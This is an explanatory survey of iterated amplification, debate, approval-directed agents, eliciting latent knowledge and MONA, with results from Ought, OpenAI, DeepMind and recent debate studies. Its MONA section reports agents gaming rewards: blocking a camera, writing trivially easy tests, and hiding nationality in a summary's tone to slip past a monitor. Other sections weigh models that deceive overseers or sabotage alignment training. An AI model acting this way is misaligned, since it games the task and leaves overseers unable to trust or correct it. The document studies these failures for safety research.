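The human's reliance on M raises a related problem, because the combined procedure uses M as an adviser but rewards it when the person it advises wins. Christiano and colleagues considered the largest conceptual difference between the two methods to be who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of M answers each one, while in debate the answers come from a debater trained to defend a particular conclusion. If the human arguing for Alaska asks the combined procedure's M how long a passport takes, a reply of "eight weeks" helps more than the true "six". The imitation loss discourages such false answers, and so does the opponent, who can check the figure. Trainers could also hide from M which side is asking, although the question itself may reveal it.

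### Will the two sides oppose each other, and will they ever stop?

Another commenter doubted that the reward would teach the two sides to oppose each other. If there is a right answer that might convince the judge, M will learn to give it on both even and odd turns, because it earns a reward either way. The commenter suspected the procedure would instead train M to use the growing debate record to reach an ending, and to make its answers and the human's more alike.

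If both sides recommend Bali, that isn't necessarily a failure, since Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would learn to give the true answer. But when the sides agree, the reward contains little information. M receives +1 for recommending Bali on one side and −1 on the other, and the two roughly cancel. The reward becomes informative again if the second speaker gains by criticising the first answer, which depends on the judge. Hubinger's judge has to say which arguments were more helpful in answering the question. A judge who rewards exposing a mistake will encourage criticism, while one who looks only for a good final answer may encourage the second speaker to repeat the first answer.

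The same commenter pointed out that the debate continues until an amplified human is satisfied, which may never happen if M is weak. Suppose each argument has the same chance of being sufficient. If that chance is 50%, the average debate has two arguments. At 2% it has fifty, and each needs a separate decision about whether to stop, so a single training question takes an average of 101 answers, including the verdict. M's answers are very poor at the start of training, so the longest debates would come early, when their outcomes are least useful for training.

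Nobody in the discussion replied to these two points. A weak M is the easier problem to fix. Trainers could limit the number of turns, as Irving and colleagues did, or start with questions that a human can answer with little help. They could also rely mostly on the imitation loss early in training, because M can learn from an amplified human's argument even when nobody has won the debate.

### Would a simpler reward do as well?

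The survey cites the debate version as an example of a more general method, amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective. In this method, M also learns to imitate the amplified human, and the reward depends on how well the amplified human performs in some environment. For the holiday question, the environment could be a booking simulator that needs no opponent or judge and awards points when a traveller reaches the destination on time, within budget and with the right documents.

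Hubinger thinks any such reward gives M more information than imitation alone and can teach it to carry out long tasks, where the benefit of a good decision may appear only much later. The imitation loss gives M something to learn from while rewards are still rare. The reward also requires M to present its knowledge in a form a human can use, which might make M easier to oversee. But M might instead learn to trick the human into doing whatever scores well.

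In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called the debate version a reasonable algorithm to study, but suspected that a simpler one without debate would have the same advantages. This is probably right for some tasks. If a simulator can reliably determine whether the traveller arrived, it will penalise an invented processing time at least as well as an opponent would, with far fewer resources. But nobody can write a simulator that scores advice on economic policy or the interpretation of an experiment. Amplification is meant for such questions, and debate can provide a reward for them as long as a judge can pick a winner. Debate's reward is also closer to the task of imitation, since arguing well and answering well require much of the same knowledge. Points in an unrelated video game would be much less likely to help M once the reward had faded out.

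With either kind of reward, amplification is no longer purely supervised learning, in which a model only copies given answers, so training becomes more adversarial. This may not be a serious loss, since Irving wrote that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely very heavily on amplification being purely supervised.

The two signals can also be kept in separate models. In a comment that Hubinger quotes, Christiano imagined training an agent and a question-answerer side by side, so that the question-answerer always "knows everything the agent knows". He preferred this to training the agent first and teaching it to answer questions afterwards, because the answers would then miss patterns the agent had learned from its main task and would be too poor to supervise it.

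The survey develops this into a method where the agent learns from the reward while M learns to imitate the amplified human. M must also give the human enough information to predict what the agent will do and how its environment will respond. At the end, the developers discard the agent and use only M. M never receives a reward for success, so its training gives it less incentive to deceive anyone, but the developers have to train two models and keep the agent safe in the meantime.

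### Has anyone tried the combined procedure?

No implementation of Hubinger's combined procedure was known as of December 2026. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is the closest published experiment, and it mixes a debate signal with a small amount of imitation. The debaters began as a model trained on examples, then learned from pairs of arguments in which one was better than the other for winning the debate. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 such pairs, drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions about reading passages. The researchers also kept a supervised loss, the kind used for imitation, with a weight of 0.005.

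This shows that the two kinds of signal can train one model together, but the experiment lacked the amplified human that most distinguishes Hubinger's proposal, so the debaters had no improving target to imitate. Kenton and colleagues also trained models through debate without amplified humans. Hubinger's plan to fade out the reward works only if winning debates makes a model better at imitating an amplified human, which nobody has yet measured.

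## How would the trained model be used to choose plans and actions?

The combined procedure trains M to answer questions, but people also want AI systems that make plans and carry them out. M can help because a choice between actions is also a question, such as which of two plans is better.

### Comparing two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The results of each design would take ten years to appear, which is too slow to train M on. Instead, H splits the question, and the parts split further:

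```
Which design is better?
├── Which is more useful?
│   ├── Which routes and groups of users does each serve well or badly?
│   ├── How many people will use each, and how many can it carry?
│   └── How long are the waits, and how common are delays?
├── Which costs less?
│   ├── What did comparable projects cost to build?
│   ├── What will maintenance cost each year?
│   ├── How much disruption will construction cause?
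│   └── How should we weigh costs now against costs later?
└── What could go wrong with each design?
```

Most of the questions at the bottom of the tree are about facts. Value judgements come up mainly when H combines the answers, for example to decide which risks are acceptable, or whether faster journeys for most people justify a worse service for a few. Some also come up lower in the tree. For example, how to weigh present costs against later ones depends partly on interest rates, which M can look up, and partly on how much the city values the interests of its future residents.

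In this invented example, design A costs $1 billion to build and $20 million a year to maintain, while design B costs $800 million to build and $35 million a year to maintain. The table shows each design's total cost over forty years, with later costs discounted at three different yearly rates.

| Yearly discount | Design A | Design B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,800 million | $2,200 million | A |
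| 3% | $1,462 million | $1,609 million | A |
| 10% | $1,196 million | $1,142 million | B |

The estimates of building and maintenance costs are the same in every row, but the cheaper design changes.

M learns facts and value judgements together, because it trains on H's final answers, which already combine them. If H always discounts at 3%, M will learn to favour designs that are cheap to maintain while it learns what maintenance costs. Christiano and colleagues want M to learn the goal and the skill together so that nobody has to write the goal as a reward function first. But an answer of "design A" doesn't reveal the discount rate behind it. A city less patient than H could get the wrong recommendation without noticing, unless it also asks M about the rate or combines the lower-level answers itself.

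Splitting a task among copies of M doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, M can still learn from the result.

### Advice and approval

The simplest way to use M is as an adviser. M compares the designs, and a person asks follow-up questions and makes the decision. This suits a choice a city makes once in a generation, but an AI agent running the trains might make thousands of decisions a day, too many for a person to consider.

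Christiano proposed another use in 2014, in an essay now on Arbital called *Approval directed agents*. For each available action, the agent asks a question-answerer something like, "How would the overseer rate this action, from 0 to 1, if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think?" The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the question-answerer predicts the rating, the overseer does not have to spend hours thinking or rate anything. The imagined overseer can also have assistants, so Amp(M) can serve as the overseer.

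A goal-directed agent chooses whatever it expects to bring about some outcome, such as winning a game of chess. An approval-directed agent makes the moves its overseer would consider good, even if the overseer would not appreciate a better move. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. Christiano suggests raising this limit by applying approval to smaller steps. The overseer could rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, and billions of sensible small choices could together produce much better chess than the overseer plays.

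In return for this limit, Christiano expects errors to do less damage. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, and people will soon notice. By contrast, a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* distinguishes teaching an AI system what people approve of from teaching it human values, whose nuances are hard to learn. *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, points out that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an agent killing them. An agent with a roughly correct idea of approval would also ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, giving people a chance to correct its other mistakes.

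The overseer still has to choose the ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it is safe. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour and 0 to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the detour's expected rating rises to slightly above 0.995. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

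### Rewarding a separate agent

M's answers can also serve as the reward for another model. This is useful when a task takes a lot of practice, such as controlling trains from raw sensor data, and M only has to judge how well the other model did.

Developers then have to decide when to train the question-answerer. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* describes a problem for any method of aligning AI systems built with current techniques. If developers use amplification or debate from the start, their system may fall behind those built with the newest methods. If they build the most powerful system first and align it afterwards, it may develop its own goals and sabotage the alignment training.

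In the comments, Christiano suggested training the agent and the question-answerer jointly as a way around this. Hubinger quotes that suggestion in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*.

Christiano's other reason for joint training is that a question-answerer added afterwards would miss patterns the agent had learned. This reason applies even if the agent has no harmful goals. For example, the agent running the trains might learn from millions of hours of data that a certain vibration comes before brake failure. A question-answerer added afterwards would learn mainly from people's questions and answers, which may never mention that vibration. The agent could then send out a train even though it could predict that the brakes would fail, and the question-answerer would not detect the problem.

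A commenter asked whether joint training would be competitive, for example whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, would have played nearly as well if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano replied that one could also ask whether AlphaStar would stay as good if it learned to answer questions afterwards. He called both questions empirical and guessed that the answer was probably yes, with care. According to a summary drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, joint training might need only slightly more resources if the question-answerer used only knowledge the model already had, but it could turn out to need far more.

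### Getting an honest report of what the agent knows

Joint training can give the question-answerer access to the agent's knowledge, but the question-answerer may not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible sequence of actions, a model predicts what the vault's camera would show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best.

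Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look good, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the tampering. To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

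Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | "No" | "No" |
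| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably with the camera | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and the two reporters give the same answers to those. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes.

Amplification and debate could help people understand and label more complicated cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that these methods produce honest assistants, but find that people's understanding could still lag behind what the predictor learns. The assistants have to improve people's understanding through hypotheses, experiments and explanations, while training adjusts the predictor directly to fit the data, which may take much less compute for some kinds of knowledge. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might take far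 less compute to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. If a plan to tamper with the camera relied on physics that even the assisted human had not learned, a reporter that simulated the assisted human would miss the tampering.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, regardless of how likely that failure is. They also think direct translation may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed. But trusting M's answers about plans still requires a reason to think M would learn direct translation, and good labels alone do not provide one.

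Developers could avoid the problem by never using plans that people can't understand. Approval-directed agents come close to this, because an overseer can refuse to approve an action whose purpose is unclear. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that incomprehensible plans will work so well that somebody will use them anyway.

### Plans built on unfamiliar concepts

Refusing such plans could severely limit an agent that is supposed to make discoveries. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses this in a March 2026 essay, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. Suppose an AI system is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Predicting the overseer's rating doesn't help, because the overseer has no idea what the phrase means.

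Byrnes takes this problem and a second one from Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. The second is that an agent doing useful work would evaluate billions of possible plans, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and this substitute might disagree with the overseer.

In *Act based agents*, Christiano responds to the first problem by arguing that the overseer only has to be "within striking distance" of the agent. The overseer could spend a few days, with help from other AI systems, understanding a decision that the agent made in seconds. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that developers could reward the agent for explaining the strange concept in a way that the simulated overseer understands, since the agent must have formed it from other concepts, some of them presumably simpler. If no explanation succeeds, the overseer should reject the plan, because the concept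 may be nonsense.

These replies assume that explanations don't take too many resources to produce, which the protein example calls into question. A more intelligent overseer might not solve the problem either. *Informed oversight*, on Arbital, argues that an agent can have trouble judging the work of a less intelligent one. For example, an art expert may not be able to tell whether a painting is original without knowing which other paintings the artist had seen.

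Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification could produce AI systems powerful enough to play an important role in causing or preventing a catastrophe, but wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents because of how they would judge a plan to manipulate their overseer. An agent that wants a high rating in the future could get one by brainwashing the person who gives it. An approval-directed agent judges the plan by what the person would think of it now, before any brainwashing, and the person would be appalled.

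Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest too. Alex could win Hugh's approval by pretending to be honest. But when he considers this plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan becomes unattractive.

The example suggests that imagined approval can guide a generally intelligent mind, at least some of the time. Byrnes accepts that Alex might still deceive Hugh if he had strong enough reasons. When a commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it stopped matching what is good, Byrnes replied that the essay contained no plan for aligning AI. Byrnes also says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a solution to Demski's two problems.

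### Harm that takes several steps

An overseer who understands every action may still miss the harm that several of them do together. Closing either of two neighboring stations for repairs may be reasonable, but closing both on the same day could cut off a whole district. The overseer can prevent this by checking which stations are already closed before approving another closure. The problem is harder when early actions make the overseer worse at judging later ones.

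Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method designed for this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow it, so an agent can profit from an early step that helps it cheat later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

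where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is worthwhile.

One of the three tests used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 points for every step it took. The camera was supposed to end the game as soon as it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. This raised its score because the second box earned as many points as a hundred steps lost. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

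In another test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. MONA used the same rewards for each step. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

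In the third test, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten version. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

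MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test. An agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. MONA only removes an incentive to learn harmful sequences of actions, so a model that has picked up a harmful goal in some other way could still carry out such a sequence.

Critics of such training also argue that an overseer can rate a step well only by predicting where it leads. If the finished plan would mislead the overseer, a detailed enough prediction of it might too. For example, to judge the first paragraph of a propaganda novel, an overseer might have to imagine the rest of the book.

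MONA may also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer can't foresee. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, not for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

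### Debating an action after it happens

A debate could help the overseer see the consequences of an action. Stopping for a debate before every step would make an agent very slow, but Google DeepMind researchers point out that the debate can take place after the action. They expect debates about agents already in use to serve as audits, not to block actions.

This works well when people can undo the agent's mistakes. A city can withdraw a bad timetable the following week, but it can't easily move a tunnel, so the debate about a tunnel has to happen before the city builds it.

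Another advantage of a later debate is that the judge can see what actually happened. But this can create a problem if developers use the verdict as a reward. In a variation of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on the loan decision a fixed model made from it, instead of on how good the summary looked. The model writing the summaries went back to conveying nationality through its tone, even though it was still trained with MONA.

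Developers could limit this risk by having the debaters argue only about what the agent could have known when it acted. They could also keep the verdicts out of training and use them only to decide whether the agent should stay in service.

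## Can hard questions be answered by splitting them into small ones?

Amplification gives M something to learn only if a human with several copies of M answers better than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption of the method. For the questions M trains on, it requires that

quality of Amp(M)'s answers > quality of M's answers

Any improvement of Amp(M) over M satisfies the inequality, however inefficient the teamwork. But the inequality has to hold in every round, and M keeps improving while H stays the same. The gain also has to be larger than what distillation loses. If M gets 70% of questions right, Amp(M) gets 72%, and distillation loses three percentage points, the next M will get only 69% right.

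The factored cognition hypothesis is a stronger claim: according to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, every question can be split into easier subquestions whose answers settle the original one. The hope is that repeated splitting leads to questions a smart person can answer in fifteen minutes. Something like this has to be true at every level of difficulty for M to keep improving, because progress might stop at the first level where questions can't be split into easier ones. Even when a good split exists, H might not be clever enough to find it.

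Christiano and colleagues are encouraged that human organisations often achieve far more than individuals. They expect copies of M to be easier to coordinate than employees. Each copy works only on the question it receives, so nobody has to manage incentives or office politics, and the copies can work one after another if they can't work in parallel.

### Ten minutes per person

Ought supported several tests with people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes one that ran from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A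 player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. However, 15 of the problems never got more than five players, and nobody made a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

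Players spent much of their time catching up on earlier players' work. One player recalls opening a ten-page document and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. The program was too complex for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. Players made more progress when someone had left them a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

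A relay is a single line of people, whereas amplification uses a tree. Ought (2018) was developing a web application called Mosaic for tests with trees, in which each participant sees only one subquestion. After switching from producing answers to comparing them, Ought also used trees to judge arguments.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Factored evaluation divides the work of checking an answer. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. In both cases the expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review then each rated one step, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

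Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of about 50 claims, roughly half of them true.

| What the judges could use | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 0 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 | 2 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 | 1 | 69% |

With subclaims, the procedure accepted only one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

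These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. The best setting took roughly the lowest rating any judge gave a step and passed the step if that rating was above 23%. When Ought took the median rating and required 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. The results do not show whether adding subclaims worked better than using quotations alone.

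Many of the errors came from meaning that was spread across the review. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the expert supported it with phrases that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from details throughout the review but not from any short quotation. True claims failed for a similar reason when a reviewer's praise for a film built up over a whole paragraph and no single sentence expressed it.

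Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. Larger trees would give judges more of the context, but they would also contain more steps, and one failed step was enough to reject a true claim.

### Summarising books and reading papers

OpenAI researchers soon tried splitting a task into parts and having a language model do most of them. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different levels, without having to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback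 from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

They tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had never seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors carried over from lower levels to higher ones.

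Some errors came from the splitting itself. The model was given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and it reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end. Love or resentment can also build up through moments too minor for a chapter summary, even when it is a main theme of the book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting" for this reason.

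They trained the model on part of what the splitting produced. It learned to write summaries at every level, and at the higher levels it worked from summaries by earlier versions. But they did not train a model to summarize a book directly, which is the step that corresponds to distillation. This would have required a model that could read a whole book at once.

Ought later studied question splitting with language models instead of people. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), developers manually split questions about scientific papers into smaller ones. They ran each version of the split on papers with known answers, found the step that failed, and split it further or changed its instructions.

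| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

The first result comes from only 20 trials, so it represents a rise from 5 correct descriptions to 13.

For the simpler question of whether a trial used a placebo, accuracy rose from 71% to 98% when the developers combined two approaches. One followed their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any received a placebo. The other applied the question to each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Almost all the improvement came from the second approach. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, but described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

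Reppert and colleagues say that splitting questions helped mostly by letting the model use long documents better, which is weaker evidence that people can divide up difficult reasoning. They also cite work by Press and colleagues in which models wrongly answered about 40% of the questions whose subquestions they had all answered correctly, so combining answers is a separate skill. The finished programs still had to make all their model calls for every new paper, because nobody trained the model to give the improved answers directly.

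### Models that call themselves

Newer systems leave the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model, which writes short programs to search the text, cut it up, and send the pieces to further model calls. They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which sent its subquestions to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The tasks included CodeQA, a set of questions about large software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are scattered among 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of entries.

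The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With programs but no calls | One level of calls | Three levels of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
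| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

In the first two tasks, the text was often too long for GPT-5 to read at once, and nearly all of the improvement came from programs that searched it. An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did about as well, scoring 64.0 and 94.0. On OOLONG, programs alone made the results worse, and one level of calls raised the score from 36 to 56. On OOLONG-Pairs, further levels kept helping, and the coding agent scored only 4.8. Calls therefore helped most when the model had to make many small, separate judgements, which is the easiest kind of work to divide.

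Costs varied a lot from question to question. With two levels of calls, OOLONG questions cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reports worse problems: redundant calls, long delays and explosive growth in the number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a much larger model splitting up tasks, which improved its results by a median of 28.3%. It learned to write the programs and make the calls, much as the human predictor H' learned to split questions in 2018. It did not learn to answer in one pass, so it still has to split each new question.

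In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model pauses, gives a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and continues with only the copy's answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models learn to work this way and reports that they generalise to new domains. If so, developers may not have to teach models a separate way to split each kind of question.

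Several copies of a model can also do better than one without splitting the question. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, and a selection procedure without access to the hidden tests picked a correct one on 76.4%. Making eight attempts and selecting one takes more than eight times the computation of a single attempt.

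The selection works even with a weak judge. By their formula, if a judge picks the better of two attempts 60% of the time, the majority of 151 independent votes will be right at least 95% of the time. But votes from one model may share mistakes, and no judge can help with the 21% of tasks where every attempt failed. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave judges more information about the surrounding code, the share of the possible gain the judges recovered rose from 24% to 40% for a fixed set of attempts by another model.

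This result satisfies the inequality that amplification requires, but it isn't evidence for or against factored cognition. It also relies on searching for the answer a judge likes best, so it has the same risks as approval-based amplification. The model stayed fixed, so there was again no distillation.

*Self-Verified Distillation* and *MagicBeanStalk* did train on such answers, but the first used complete solutions and the second needed reference answers. So neither shows that a model can learn to answer hard questions from splitting alone and then use what it learned to split harder ones.

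### Does one mind have to hold the whole problem?

Sceptics doubt that the most important kinds of thinking can be divided. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* considers the possibility that every relevant task needs "global integration", meaning that one agent has to go through all the information and steps. Writing a poem or finding a mathematical proof might be impossible to split up, just as nine people can't complete a pregnancy in one month.

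The essay also discusses Wei Dai's concern about what could happen if only some tasks divide well. Designing a more destructive weapon might be easier to split up than working out how to get countries to cooperate. Amplification would then make M better at designing weapons than at getting countries to cooperate, which could make the world more dangerous even if M always tried to help.

One engineer supports the sceptical view with experience from design teams. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is to change an algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser won't think of that. The engineer expects that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

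Defenders reply that copies of M would not have the conflicting interests that economists blame for much of the inefficiency of organisations. This helps with only part of the problem, because the relay players had little reason to work against each other and still lost much of their time reading notes.

Another reply is that the tests were too small. One defender of the approach never expected a handful of people to solve hard textbook exercises by splitting them up, because the theory relies on enormous trees of subquestions. That is a fair point about Ought's results, but it also means that hardly any affordable test with people could count against the hypothesis.

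Some problems need no insight if the tree is unlimited. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that HCH could play perfect chess by having its humans examine every possible move and reply. M could never learn to do this because the tree contains far too many positions. H therefore has to find a split that not only works in principle but also improves on M's own answer with the number of copies that trainers can run.

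Christiano and colleagues give a better reply. They argue that M doesn't have to copy H's splits and may learn heuristics that "treat the problem holistically". Ought's judges had no assistant who had read the whole review, but a copy of M could read it all and tell H that the activists were adults. Today's language models can do this before any amplification begins, because they learned to read from human text.

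This works well when an insight is a quicker way to an answer the pieces could also have produced, like the shortcuts M could find in the permutation puzzle. But when the pieces lead to a wrong answer, training pushes M towards it. If H relies on the quotations and concludes that the activists are in high school, M will learn to give the same answer, even if it could have learned the truth from the full review.

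Occasional, random mistakes by H might not matter much, because M could learn the general pattern without reproducing them. But the mistakes in Ought's experiment tended to happen when the evidence was spread across the whole text, so M could learn to reproduce them in those cases.

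## Does debate make judges and trained models more accurate?

Most experiments on debate keep the debaters fixed and measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict. A few train a model on the verdicts and measure whether its answers improve. The experiments with fixed debaters help explain when training on verdicts works and when it goes wrong.

### Judges who could not read the story

The experiments of 2022 to 2024 mostly used questions about long texts. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, describes the usual setup. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge hasn't. Each debater defends one of two answers and can quote passages that the system certifies as genuine. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who guesses is right half the time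 under either procedure.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models did improve accuracy, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

All these judges lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage weakened when judges could read the text themselves, so some of it probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. A Google DeepMind study led by Zachary Kenton (2024) tested weak model judges on mathematics, programming and logic, where nothing was hidden from them, and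 found small or no gains over consultancy. People who supervise advanced AI will often be in the same position as Kenton's judges.

### People who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who is already mistaken. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half the judges began with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. For example, someone who falsely believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

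Each judge chose between two such statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues also calculated what groups of judges would have decided by voting.

| Procedure with human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
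| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each had only about a hundred. The judges in the debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence.

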